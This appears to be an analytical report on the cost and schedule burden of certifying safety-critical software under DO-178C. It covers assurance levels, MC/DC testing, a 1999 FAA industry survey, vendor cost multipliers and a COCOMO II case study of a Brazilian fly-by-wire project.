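# The cost and schedule burden of developing certified safety-critical software

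## What it means to certify safety-critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could kill or injure people. It controls airliners, keeps trains apart, fires airbags and shuts down reactors. Certification is the formal acceptance, by a regulator or independent assessor, of evidence that the software meets its safety requirements. In most of these uses, the maker may not put the software into service without certification. Assurance is the work of gaining and showing justified confidence that the software does what safety requires, and it accounts for most of the cost and time this report examines.

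Civil aviation has one of the best-documented systems for certifying safety-critical software. Its central text is DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that the American body RTCA published in December 2011, with an identical European edition called ED-12C. People in the industry have long argued over whether the standard is worth its cost. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a 2013 NASA paper by Holloway, acknowledges frequent and sometimes strident criticism but judges the record strong because nobody had yet attributed a fatal airliner accident to a software error. The paper predates the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software played a part.

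### Why testing is not enough

Testing safety-critical software is hard, first because the worst failures are allowed to happen so rarely. For a failure that would bring down an aircraft, regulators work with a figure of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of flight. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) shows how such a figure could be derived. In its example, 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways. If none of those 100 failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of at most 1 / (10⁷ × 100), or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Fleets today are much larger and fly more, so the arithmetic is dated, but the figure remains a convention.

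Testing alone cannot practically demonstrate the failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour required for the most serious failures. After T hours without a failure, the rate is below roughly 3/T with 95% confidence, so demonstrating 10⁻⁹ takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one test rig. Rushby's entire fleet, flown until retirement, would supply a three-hundredth of that. The test inputs would also have to resemble those of real service, and any correction to the program would restart the count. Testing is more practical for less serious failures, since demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 hours, which 35 rigs could run in a year.

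Running two copies of a program does little to make it more reliable, because both copies contain the same errors and will fail together when given the same input. Engineers usually deal with an unreliable part by fitting two of them, which works for hydraulic pumps because they wear out at different times.

Regulators and manufacturers have therefore added a different kind of evidence, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, calls development assurance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The regulator looks at how people built and checked the software as well as how it behaves.

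DO-178C lists objectives that the developer must show it has met. In a preliminary sort of the 71 objectives that apply to the most critical software, Holloway placed 21 in the direct argument that the software is correct, for example that the executable code complies with its requirements. Another 36, about half the list, concern how much to trust that argument, for example that the developer has a working system for reporting problems and controlling changes. A program could in principle be correct without meeting these 36. The remaining 14 supply context.

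There is a puzzle in this, which Rushby states well. The tolerable failure rates differ by factors of a hundred between grades of software, but the objectives are all about correctness, and developers of more critical software simply satisfy more of them. Why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower rate of failure? The answer he favours, which he credits to Littlewood and others, is that assurance raises the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults altogether. For software that acts on demand, one can write:

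P(failure) = P(software has a dangerous fault) × P(failure, given such a fault)

Extra checking lowers the first factor, and testing puts an upper bound on the second. If assessors put the first at 10⁻⁴, testing has to support only 10⁻⁵ for the second to bring the product to 10⁻⁹. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a judgement of the first factor. Rushby remarks that this question has received little attention, so it remains unclear how much safety each additional objective adds.

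The developer can also organise the evidence in a safety case instead of following a standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rushby thinks it can fit a particular system more closely and avoid wasted effort, whereas a general standard may be too onerous in some places and too lax in others. But standards draw on decades of shared experience, and a bad safety case can go unnoticed. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

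### From a hazard to a level

All these schemes grade software by how bad its failure could be. Such a grade is generally called an integrity level. Civil aviation uses Design Assurance Levels (DALs), which run from Level A, the strictest, to Level E.

Take the function that moves fuel between an airliner's tanks. It keeps the aircraft in balance, limits the load on the structure and keeps the engines supplied. The manufacturer's safety engineers begin by listing the ways in which it could go wrong. It could stop, it could do the wrong thing, or it could act when nobody wants it to. Simple loss of a function is often the mildest of these. For every case the engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people aboard, in each phase of flight and in bad conditions as well as good, and they place the answer in one of five classes that the FAA defines:

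- No safety effect: at most an inconvenience to passengers or cabin crew.
- Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the pilots.
- Major: a significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly with injuries.
- Hazardous: a large loss of margin, pilots too burdened to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew.
- Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

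Suppose the pumps stop. The pilots see a warning and transfer the fuel by hand, which keeps them busy but leaves them in control, and the engineers might call this major. Suppose instead that the software drains the tanks that feed the engines while the display shows nothing unusual. Both engines stop, and the failure is catastrophic. (The details are invented, and a real classification would depend on the aircraft.)

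The engineers now revise the design. They might add a separate low-fuel warning, or a mechanical limit on how far a tank can drain. Each addition introduces its own hazards, so they must repeat the analysis. They must also follow a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely.

Software is assigned the level that matches the worst failure it could still cause or contribute to after other safeguards are considered. If the fuel software can still help to starve the engines, it is Level A. If the mechanical limit rules that out and the worst remaining outcome is a major one, it is Level C. The *DO 178C Technical Briefing* from LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, places the hazard analysis before system development begins, so a manufacturer is committed to much of the assurance work before anyone has written code.

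The software team then receives a set of requirements and has to show that its program meets them. The earlier safety analysis is meant to ensure that these are the right requirements. Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78*, a study for the FAA, that DO-178C depends heavily on that analysis. If the requirements are wrong, a team can satisfy every objective and still deliver a program that does the wrong thing. Rushby finds that most software errors come from incorrect requirements.

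### The levels compared

The table gives the number of DO-178C objectives at each level and compares the levels with those of other industries. Industrial and rail systems use Safety Integrity Levels (SIL 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest), and cars use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL A to D, with D the strictest). Carmakers use the label "QM" (quality management) for functions that need only ordinary good practice.

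| Worst failure (aircraft) | Aircraft level | DO-178C objectives | Industry and rail | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | SIL 4 | no counterpart |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | SIL 3 | ASIL D |
| Major | C | 62 | SIL 2 | ASIL B or C |
| Minor | D | 26 (some sources: 24) | SIL 1 | ASIL A |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | none | QM |

The rows show only a rough order of strictness. An aircraft level depends on the severity of the failure, while a SIL corresponds to a band of tolerable dangerous-failure rates. Engineers determine an ASIL by combining the severity of the harm with how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. One death is enough for the top severity class in a car, whereas the catastrophic class in an aircraft starts at two. Meeting ASIL D is therefore not equivalent to meeting Level B, and a cost figure from one industry does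 not apply to another just because their levels share a row.

The numbers of objectives for Levels A and B are settled. For Level C, *DO-178C Guidance*, from Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, gives 62, while Holloway's 2013 paper gives 63. Holloway and Graydon's level-by-level account supports 62, because it shows Level B adding seven objectives to Level C.

Published counts of the objectives at Level D differ. One source gives 24, but Rapita Systems and Holloway both give 26, and the standard's history supports them. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 28 objectives at this level. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, records that the new edition dropped three of them and added one, on files of configuration data, which brings the total to 26. The number is still worth checking in Annex A of the standard before using it in a contract or a budget.

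Cost does not rise in proportion to these counts. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but one of them is MC/DC, the strictest measure of how thoroughly tests have exercised the code, and Level A also requires someone other than the author to do more of the checking.

### Who does the work, who approves it and who pays

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) makes the applicant, the company seeking approval, responsible for carrying out the planned activities and producing the evidence. The applicant sends some of the evidence to the regulator and keeps the rest ready for inspection. Companies are not legally required to use DO-178C and may propose another way of showing that their software is safe, but a company that chooses the standard must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA, the European regulator, accepts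 the same standard on closely matching terms in its own guidance document, *AMC 20-115D*.

Regulators approve aircraft software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment, so the company that writes the fuel software may be a supplier several contracts away from the manufacturer that answers to the regulator.

Checking that a developer has met all the objectives takes a great deal of labour, and in the United States the industry supplies much of it. Rushby wrote in 2011 that the FAA approves individual engineers to oversee the work on its behalf, and that these engineers are employed by the companies they oversee. He concedes that this looks like a conflict of interest, but argues that the engineers know their systems better than outsiders could and that the arrangement puts far more people on the job than the FAA could hire.

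Who does the review also affects how the developer pays for it. The FAA charges no fee for its services, while European authorities do, so a developer can pay for the same review through fees in Europe and through its own payroll in America. Either way, the developer bears most of the cost at first and tries to recover it from customers. Outside aviation, rail suppliers commonly pay an independent assessor, and American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

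### What counts as the cost

Published figures for "the cost of certification" can refer to different things. Assurance cost is the cost of all assurance work, including work a careful developer would do without a regulator. Certification cost is the part that the developer incurs only to satisfy a regulator or assessor.

Certification cost is small if it includes only the work of dealing with the authority. Only three DO-178C objectives concern this work, and Holloway and Graydon note that they are the same from Level D up to Level A. But the regulator's needs also change how developers do everything else. A careful company would test its fuel software anyway, but without certification it might not record each test in enough detail for a stranger to trace it to a requirement years later.

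One change that Pothon describes shows the difference between the cost of writing software and the cost of certifying it. DO-178B required developers of Level D software to provide evidence of its source code, the text that programmers write. Every program has source code whether or not it is certified, but the requirement for evidence added a certification cost because a company that bought a finished component could not meet it if the vendor kept the source private. DO-178C removed the requirement at Level D, mainly to make such components easier to use. The change did not reduce the amount of code to be written, but it let some developers buy components that they would otherwise have had to replace or do without.

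In most cases, it is hard to separate the cost of certification from the cost of building the software. The split depends on what the developer would have done without a regulator, and companies do not build the same flight-control program with and without certification to compare the costs. Any split is therefore an estimate, and a firm that sells a way of cutting certification costs has a reason to estimate them high.

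Readers of a cost figure also need to know whether it is a one-off cost or a cost per unit sold. Assurance is mostly a one-off cost, because the developer pays for it once per design and further copies of the software cost almost nothing. If the assurance of a program costs $10 million, that is $100,000 per aircraft over 100 aircraft, or $10 per car over a million cars. Extra hardware, such as a second fuel sensor, adds its price to every aircraft built. Some of the assurance cost can recur when approved software is changed, because the developer must repeat part of the work.

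A claim that certification adds, say, 50% means little unless the reader knows what it is 50% of. The base could be the cost of writing the software, the price of the equipment that contains it or the price of the aircraft. A cost multiplier, the cost of software at one integrity level divided by its cost at some baseline, also depends on the baseline chosen. Measured against ordinary commercial software, the multiplier includes the cost of good engineering practice, most of which is already part of the baseline when that is Level E software from a disciplined aerospace firm.

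## The activities that produce the cost

Much of the labour in certifying software goes into records that tie each small piece of behaviour to a reason for it and to evidence that it works. Suppose an airliner's brake controller measures how fast each wheel is turning and eases the brake on any wheel that is about to skid. A faulty sensor could make it ease brakes that ought to be on, so the controller must reject an implausible reading. Suppose too that the safety engineers have placed this software at Level A. (The example is imaginary, but the steps are those of DO-178C.)

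### One requirement at Level A

The team starts with a high-level requirement, which specifies what the software must do but not how. Here, the requirement is that the controller ignore an implausible wheel speed and keep using the last good one. A second engineer checks that the requirement agrees with the braking system's design and can be tested, then files a signed checklist. At Level A, someone other than the author must do many of the reviews, a rule called independence.

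"Implausible" is too vague to code, so the team writes low-level requirements that are detailed enough to program from. These define a reading as implausible if it exceeds 250 knots or has jumped by more than a set amount since the previous one. At touchdown, however, a wheel spins up from rest to landing speed in a fraction of a second, so the team decides to ignore jumps until the aircraft has been on the ground for two seconds. The high-level requirement doesn't mention this delay, so the standard treats it as a derived requirement. The team must refer it to the safety engineers, who will want to know what happens if a sensor fails during those two seconds.

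The code is a few lines long. Another engineer compares it with the low-level requirements and with the company's coding rules.

Testers work from the requirements because tests derived from the code would pass even where the code was wrong. The 250-knot limit alone needs three tests, at 249, 250 and 251 knots. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) recommends this pattern because a program with the wrong limit could still pass tests set far from the correct one. For each test, the team files the inputs, the expected result and the actual result, and another engineer reviews them.

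A tool records which parts of the code the tests exercise, a measure known as structural coverage. If the tests miss some code, the team has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose and have to be removed. The team must derive any new test from a requirement rather than write it just to reach the untested code. If no such requirement exists, the team must first write one and have it reviewed.

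A compiler translates the programmer's source code into object code, the instructions the computer runs. It may add instructions that correspond to nothing in the source, such as a check that the program stays within a table of values. At Level A the team must verify these additions separately. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes tracing source to object code as a long-standing difficulty, because few tools supported it. Only object code that cannot be traced to the source needs extra work, but Hayhurst and colleagues warn of a common misconception that the team must repeat MC/DC on the object code.

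Throughout, the team records two-way links from the system requirement through both levels of software requirement to the code and the tests, a practice called traceability. If someone later lowers the limit to 240 knots, the team can use the links to find the code to change and the tests to repeat. The team can also use them to find any code that isn't linked to a requirement.

Finally, the team sends the authority a plan, an index of every item in the approved version, and a summary of the work it did. An engineer acting for the FAA typically audits the project at four points: when the plans are ready, when about half the requirements, design and code exist, when about half the verification is done, and at the end. The auditor may pick the wheel-speed requirement and ask to follow its links to a test result.

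| Item on file | Level A | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement and its review | yes, with independence | yes | yes |
| Low-level requirements and their review | yes, with independence | yes | no |
| Review of the code | yes, with independence | yes | no |
| Tests of the high-level requirement | yes | yes | yes |
| Tests of the low-level requirements | yes | yes | no |
| Structural coverage | MC/DC | statement coverage | none |
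| Check of untraceable object code | yes | no | no |
| Trace links | down to code and tests | down to code and tests | high-level requirement and its tests only |
| Plan, index, summary and audits | yes | yes | yes |

The rows on testing and coverage follow Hayhurst and colleagues, who describe DO-178B; DO-178C kept the same grading. Level B is close to Level A, but it uses a weaker coverage measure and doesn't require a check of the object code. The number of objectives falls steeply at Level D because the team no longer has to produce evidence about its low-level requirements or its code.

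### Three conditions and four tests

MC/DC is the most disputed item in the table. The wheel-speed check comes down to one line of logic:

reject = R or (J and G)

R means that the reading is above the limit, J that it has jumped, and G that the aircraft has been on the ground for two seconds. Each of the three is a condition, a statement that is either true or false and has no smaller logical parts. The whole expression is a decision. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay as they are. Four tests are enough:

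| Test | R: above limit | J: jumped | G: on ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | accept |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | reject |
| 3 | no | yes | no | accept |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | reject |

Tests 2 and 3 isolate G. In both, the speed is within the limit and has jumped. Only the time on the ground differs, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 2 isolate J in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate R.

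Levels C and B require less than MC/DC. Level C requires statement coverage, meaning that the tests run every statement at least once, which test 2 alone could do here. Level B adds decision coverage, meaning that each decision must come out both true and false, and tests 1 and 2 would be enough for that. Suppose the programmer forgot about touchdown and wrote "R or J". Tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 3 would fail, revealing that the controller discards good readings just as the aircraft lands. A careful tester would have written test 3 from the requirement anyway, but if nobody did, MC/DC would show the team that a test was missing.

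For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. With three conditions, that is 4 tests against 8. With 36, it is 37 against about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions from the software of five Level A avionics units in 1995, and two of the expressions had 36 conditions or more.

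The minimum of n + 1 tests is not always attainable when the same condition appears twice in a decision, because one appearance cannot change while the other stays fixed. But *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (2025) reports that n + 1 tests suffice for 99.7% of decisions in large avionics systems.

In the 1995 count, about 81% of the expressions had a single condition. For these, MC/DC and decision coverage are the same, so the extra requirement at Level A applies to fewer than a fifth of the decisions. Engineers spend their effort working from the requirements to find inputs that produce the right combination of conditions deep inside the program. Running the tests takes little time.

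### What the industry said in 1999

The broadest evidence on what these activities cost comes from a survey for the FAA, which had received many complaints that parts of the approval process took time and money and added little. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports the results. The five-member team came from NASA, two universities and two consultancies, and deliberately included nobody from the manufacturers or the FAA.

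The team could not draw a random sample, because no public list exists of people who work on such software. It approached American companies with experience of DO-178B, the edition then in force, and a contact at each interested company registered colleagues. Of the 416 people registered, from more than 70 companies, 300 replied between December 1998 and February 1999, and 292 replies were usable. About two thirds of the respondents had worked on aviation software for ten years or more, and 84% had handled at least some Level A or B software. The team considered the respondents a fair cross-section of the industry, but companies chose whether to join the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to take part.

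The survey respondents gave opinions in broad grades and no figures in hours or dollars. Only those with Level A experience, about 60% of the total, answered the questions on MC/DC.

| Activity | Cost substantial or nearly prohibitive | Would do as much or almost as much if not required | Considered it somewhat or extremely valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC/DC | 74% | 24% | 48% |
| Independence | 48% | 59% | 82% |
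| Traceability | 55% | 66% | 87% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% | 57% to 79%, depending on the objective |

Quality assurance here means checking that the team followed its own approved plans and standards.

The middle column is a rough guide to certification cost. Traceability is expensive, but most of its cost would remain without certification, because two thirds of respondents said their companies would keep all or nearly all of it. 99% used the links to check that they had covered every requirement, and 91% used them to decide what to retest. Although 23% said they did traceability only for certification, all but two of them also reported using it for at least one such practical purpose.

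By contrast, 71% of respondents said their companies would do substantially less MC/DC (61%) or none (10%) if it were optional. For tool qualification, the formal demonstration that a software tool can replace a manual check, the figure was 63%. Both practices are unusual outside aviation, whereas any well-run software company does some reviewing and record-keeping. So the regulator seems to add cost mainly through a few specialised demands.

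These answers can rank the activities but can't show what share of a budget each one takes, because "substantially less" might mean half as much or a tenth as much. The question was also hypothetical, and a customer might insist on the work even if the regulator did not.

Late paperwork is closer to a pure certification cost. At or near the end of a project, 55% of respondents had been made to change documents in ways that had no effect on the approval, safety or maintenance of the product. Of these, 61% said the changes had delayed approval. About 40% produced at least some data that they used only for certification. However, respondents were not always good judges of what was necessary. More than half of the data requests they gave as examples of going beyond the rules turned out to be legitimate. Two thirds of respondents did not think the standard's data requirements were excessive.

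Regulators' inconsistency also raised costs, with no apparent safety benefit. The FAA worked through regional certification offices, and 77 respondents knew their main office well enough to rate it. Of these, 52 had worked with more than one office, and 39 of the 52 had received inconsistent guidance from different offices. Of those 39, 61% incurred major additional costs as a result. Half of the 77 said that the FAA had gone back on a verbal agreement, most often after a change of staff.

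Familiarity with the standard seemed to reduce the burden. Respondents with more DO-178B experience attributed less cost to independence, and companies with many approvals reported lower quality assurance costs, perhaps because they could spread the same staff and procedures over more projects.

### What MC/DC finds, and how long it takes

Although most firms would cut back on MC/DC, most survey respondents said it had revealed errors that other testing had missed. Of all respondents, 59% said this happened rarely, 25% occasionally and 4% frequently, while 12% said it never had. Of the 116 people who had found such errors, 21 said at least one was related to safety, 77 said none was, and 18 did not know or would not say.

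Hayhurst and colleagues say the 21 respondents found safety-critical errors, but the questionnaire used the looser term "safety-related". Some respondents may also have described the same error, since coworkers answered separately. Even so, the result contradicts the common complaint that MC/DC never finds anything important. One respondent said the errors MC/DC revealed were rare but the hardest to find.

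The 71% and the 21 are compatible, because a company can be right that MC/DC seldom repays its cost to the company, while passengers would bear much of the harm if the rare error it catches were missed. The survey does not show whether the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. It gives no cost per error, and a couple of respondents thought that simpler coverage measures would have found the same faults.

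Among all respondents, 28% had worked on a system in which a software-related error led to a service bulletin or a mandatory correction, even though the software complied with DO-178B. They named 146 causes, including 69 in requirements, 32 in design and 35 in code. Requirements were again the largest source of error. Rushby goes further and attributes no failures of flight software to programming.

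Rushby also points out that MC/DC forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because testers must reach every branch with tests derived from those requirements. Measuring coverage also reveals code that no test can reach, which might still run in circumstances nobody foresaw. Some of the benefit may therefore come before the team runs any tests, so a count of errors found in testing would not include it. One survey respondent said that knowing they would have to achieve MC/DC had improved the design.

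The best evidence on measured time comes from a small case study, *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000). Dupuy and Leveson tested about 6,000 lines of code that controlled the orientation of a scientific satellite, HETE-2. They first tested the software against its specification, then measured coverage and designed extra tests to fill the gaps. The coverage work took about 40% of all testing time, even with good tools.

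Like the wheel-speed check, much of the code that the first round had missed handled faulty sensors and other abnormal inputs. The extra tests exposed a crash that occurred when the software selected an invalid magnetometer, one of the sensors it used to work out the satellite's spin. The coverage work also revealed an outdated check on whether the solar panels had opened. The check made the software use the wrong figures for the satellite's balance, but the effect was too small to show up in ordinary testing.

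The study supports structural coverage in general more strongly than MC/DC in particular. Decision coverage could also have caught the solar-panel error, though Dupuy and Leveson regard that as luck. They identify one problem that only MC/DC revealed, and it would have done no damage. MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than decision coverage, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, so most of the 40% came from measuring coverage at all. The 40% is also a share of testing time alone, and the project never went through certification, so it did not need the full set of reviews and records.

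The evidence on the cost of MC/DC conflicts. Three quarters of those surveyed called the cost substantial or worse, but AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* calls the difference in software cost between Levels A and B "quite minor". AFuzion is a consultancy with an interest in the subject. Still, if most decisions have a single condition, the step from decision coverage to MC/DC should be modest. Survey respondents may have counted all their coverage work when they estimated the cost of MC/DC.

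There appears to be no later survey that repeats the 1999 questions, and no published time record from a certified aircraft project. Rushby notes that companies in the industry do not publish their internal data, as do Dupuy and Leveson. The 1999 answers on MC/DC are probably the most out of date. Many respondents wanted inexpensive tools for it, and several had already seen their costs fall after they began using tools. Software can now generate a minimal set of test cases for a complicated decision, although someone still has to connect each test to a requirement. MC/DC is therefore probably cheaper than it was in 1999, and more firms might now choose to keep it.

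## How much more each integrity level costs

Published estimates of the cost of Level B software range from 1.7 to more than 6 times the cost of well-run commercial software. Most come from firms that sell avionics, vehicle parts or safety advice, and none of these firms appears to have published the project records behind its figures.

The lowest estimates come from Vance Hilderman, a consultant whose firm, AFuzion, trains companies to meet DO-178C. In Electronic Design's *DO-178B*, he said that new suppliers believed the standard added 50% to 100% to development costs, while knowledgeable ones believed it added only 20%. In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (2014), he estimated that DO-178B added 20% to 40% and warned that DO-178C could cost more. AFuzion now estimates 25% to 40% for DO-178C.

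Rockwell Collins, a maker of cockpit electronics, gave much higher figures in a 2009 report for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. The report estimated the cost of certifying a future generation of aircraft radios. It is no longer at its old address on Eurocontrol's website, so its figures now circulate second hand. *What is the Development Effort?*, from Solcept, a Swiss firm that sells safety engineering, reproduces many of them and adds some rules of thumb. For cars, Beecher's *How the ISO 26262 Updates Affects You* suggests a multiplier for each ASIL. Beecher's firm, New Eagle, sells vehicle controllers and safety services.

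Several of these estimates use a baseline from the Capability Maturity Model (CMM, later CMMI), which grades software organisations by how orderly their methods are. At level 1 people improvise, and at level 5 they measure their methods and keep improving them. Level 2 or 3 describes a well-run commercial company.

| Source | Date | Baseline | Estimate | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilderman, in Electronic Design | undated | development without the standard | +20% for experienced suppliers | worked for a supplier of avionics operating systems |
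| Hilderman | 2014 | not stated | +20% to 40% (DO-178B) | consultant |
| AFuzion | undated | CMMI 2–3 | +25% to 40% overall; Level D +15%; Level C a further 35%; B to A "quite minor" | sells training and advice |
| Rockwell Collins, percentages | 2009 | CMMI 2–3 | Level D 2.0–2.9 times; Level B 4.4–6.4 times | sold avionics |
| Rockwell Collins, lines per day | 2009 | none | 3–12 at Level A, up to 25–64 at Level D | sold avionics |
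| Solcept | undated | CMMI 0–1 | Level E 3 times; D and C 5 times; B and A 7 times | sells safety engineering |
| Beecher | after 2018 | "functional system" | ASIL A 1.5–3 times; B 2–4; C 5–8; D 10 or more | sells controllers and services |

These are rules of thumb, and some are internally inconsistent. Beecher writes that cost and complexity may rise as much as tenfold with each step, which could make ASIL D up to a thousand times as expensive as ASIL A, but his own multipliers make it three to seven times as expensive, or somewhat more.

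AFuzion's steps between levels do not fit its headline range of 25% to 40% either. If Level D costs 15% more than commercial software and Level C costs 35% more than Level D, then Level C costs 1.15 × 1.35 = 1.55 times as much as commercial software. Solcept reports Hilderman's figure for the step from C to B as 10%, which brings Level B to 1.7 times. Level D is below the headline range and every other level is above it. The headline may be an average over projects that mix levels, but AFuzion does not explain the difference.

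As for Rockwell Collins, Solcept notes that the report refers to "industry averages" whose origin is unknown.

### Lines of code per day

Rockwell Collins also reported how many lines of code one person produces a day at each level. The rates look very low to programmers. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, says developers typically tell him they write 100 to 300 lines a day. He accepts that this may be true while they are coding, but the figure leaves out the time spent on requirements, design, testing, documentation and release.

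| Level | Lines per person per day | Midpoint | Cost per line, relative to Level D | Person-years for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 61 |
| B | 8–20 | 14 | 3.2 | 32 |
| C | 15–40 | 27.5 | 1.6 | 17 |
| D | 25–64 | 44.5 | 1 | 10 |

The last two columns are calculated from the midpoints, assuming 220 working days in a year. At the midpoints, a line of Level A code costs about six times as much as a line of Level D code. The ratio is 8 at the slow ends of the two ranges and 5 at the fast ends.

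A fast Level A team produces 12 lines of code a day and a slow Level B team produces 8, so the team's skill and the program's difficulty can matter more than a difference of one level.

Solcept has a similar table in hours per thousand lines, with 125 to 500 hours at Levels D and C and 400 to 2,500 at Levels B and A. These figures are almost exactly the Rockwell Collins data converted at eight hours a day, so they are probably not independent support. The table also conflicts with Solcept's own factors. Its hours imply that Levels A and B cost three to five times as much as Levels C and D, whereas the factors of 7 and 5 imply 1.4 times as much.

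### How far the baseline explains the gap

Hilderman's figures for the added cost of certification depend heavily on the baseline. Solcept reproduces another of his estimates, which starts from "basic development". Successive increases of 50%, 50% and 40% lead to safety-minded but uncertified software, at 3.15 times the starting cost. A further 40% leads to Level D, and 30% more leads to Level B, at 5.7 times the starting cost. By this estimate, Level B costs about 470% more than basic development but only about 80% more than safety-minded software.

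Solcept's factor of 7 shrinks in the same way, because it includes a factor of 3 for moving from improvised to structured development. The next table restates the estimates from roughly the same starting point, a company that already uses structured development.

| Estimate | Level D | Level B |
|---|---|---|
| AFuzion | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| Hilderman's estimate from "basic development" | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Solcept | 1.7 | 2.3 |
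| Rockwell Collins, percentages | 2.0–2.9 | 4.4–6.4 |

Differences in baseline therefore explain most of the disagreement among the consultants, whose figures for Level B ranged from 1.7 to 7 but range from 1.7 to 2.3 on a common baseline. Rockwell Collins's figure is still two to four times higher. The company knew of Hilderman's estimate of 25% to 40%, according to Solcept, and put the true addition 75 to 150 percentage points above it. So the company and Hilderman used the same baseline but disagreed about the cost.

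Different baselines also cannot explain differences in the estimated cost ratios between levels, because dividing one level's cost by another's cancels out the baseline.

| Step | AFuzion | Rockwell Collins, percentages | Rockwell Collins, lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to C | 1.35 | 1.54 | 1.6 |
| C to B | 1.10 | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| B to A | "quite minor" | – | 1.9 |
| D to B in all | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

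AFuzion estimates that Level B costs only slightly more than Level C. It says tests written from detailed requirements already exercise 80% to 90% or more of the code's branches at Level C, so Level B's stricter coverage measure adds little, and that good firms review code independently at every level. This is plausible for a disciplined firm, but AFuzion sells training and would want newcomers to believe it. AFuzion adds that most of the extra reliability of a Level A system has to come from duplicated hardware, and the software figures don't include that cost.

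In the lines-per-day figures, the cost nearly doubles between Levels B and A, although Level A adds only two objectives, possibly because the programs differ. Level A code might fly the aircraft while Level D code does something much simpler, so the ratio of two daily rates is not a true cost multiplier.

Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that Rockwell Collins's certification costs had exceeded its product development costs for the first time, because of hurdles to approval in several countries and more closely connected cockpits. This is hard to reconcile with the company's 2009 percentages, which put even Level D at double the baseline or more. Perhaps the company counts reviews and tests as development. Its accounts may also cover whole products, in which software is only one part.

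The fair baseline depends on the company developing the software. Gibbs (1994), in *Software's Chronic Crisis*, reports that about 75% of the 261 organisations rated by then were at CMM level 1. Aviation was ahead. In the 1999 survey by Hayhurst and colleagues, about half of the respondents knew their company's rating, and more than 90% of those put it at level 2 or higher. An established avionics firm can reasonably use the smaller multipliers, but a newcomer also has to pay for adopting orderly methods.

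Orderly methods may not even cost more than improvised ones. If Solcept's factor of 3 is right, a firm saves two thirds of its costs by improvising. Yet Gibbs describes a division of the defence company Raytheon that began spending $1 million a year on inspections, testing guidelines and training in 1988. Within three years it had risen two CMM levels, and it saved $7.80 in rework for every dollar it spent. Solcept and Gibbs could both be right if Solcept's baseline for improvised work leaves out the cost of later repairs.

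### A flight-control program in Brazil

One Level A project has a public record of both its planned and its actual effort. Its planners used COCOMO II, a cost model that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000. The model estimates effort in person-months of 152 hours each:

effort = 2.94 × size^E × M

Size is in thousands of lines of code. M is the product of multipliers for factors such as the required reliability, the complexity of the program and the ability of the programmers, each with a nominal value of 1. The exponent E is 0.91 plus one hundredth of the sum of five scale factors, which include how familiar the work is and how well the team works together. When E is above 1, doubling the length of a program more than doubles the effort.

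The project was a fly-by-wire system, in which software turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. A Brazilian company began work on it in 2013. An American supplier was to write the low-level software, and the Brazilian team would write the control laws, the test functions and the handling of failures. Judging by similar projects, the planners expected 140,000 lines in all. Their scale factors added up to 20.07, which made E 1.1107, and their multipliers came to 1.767:

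2.94 × 140^1.1107 × 1.767 = 1,257 person-months

The two multipliers that concern assurance most directly are reliability and documentation. The planners set reliability to 1.26, the top of its scale, and documentation to 1.23 because Level A requires many documents. With both at the nominal value of 1, the estimate falls to 1,257 / (1.26 × 1.23), or 811 person-months. By this reckoning, assurance adds 446 person-months, or 55%.

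The 55% leaves out the effect of the project's flexibility score, which the planners set very low, partly because of certification. That score raised the exponent. COCOMO II also has no setting for a DO-178C level, so it cannot distinguish Level A from Level B.

The team finished in December 2017, after 270,560 hours (1,780 person-months) of work. The estimate was 523 person-months too low, which is 29% of the actual effort or 42% of the estimate. The published error of 40% appears to be an arithmetic mistake.

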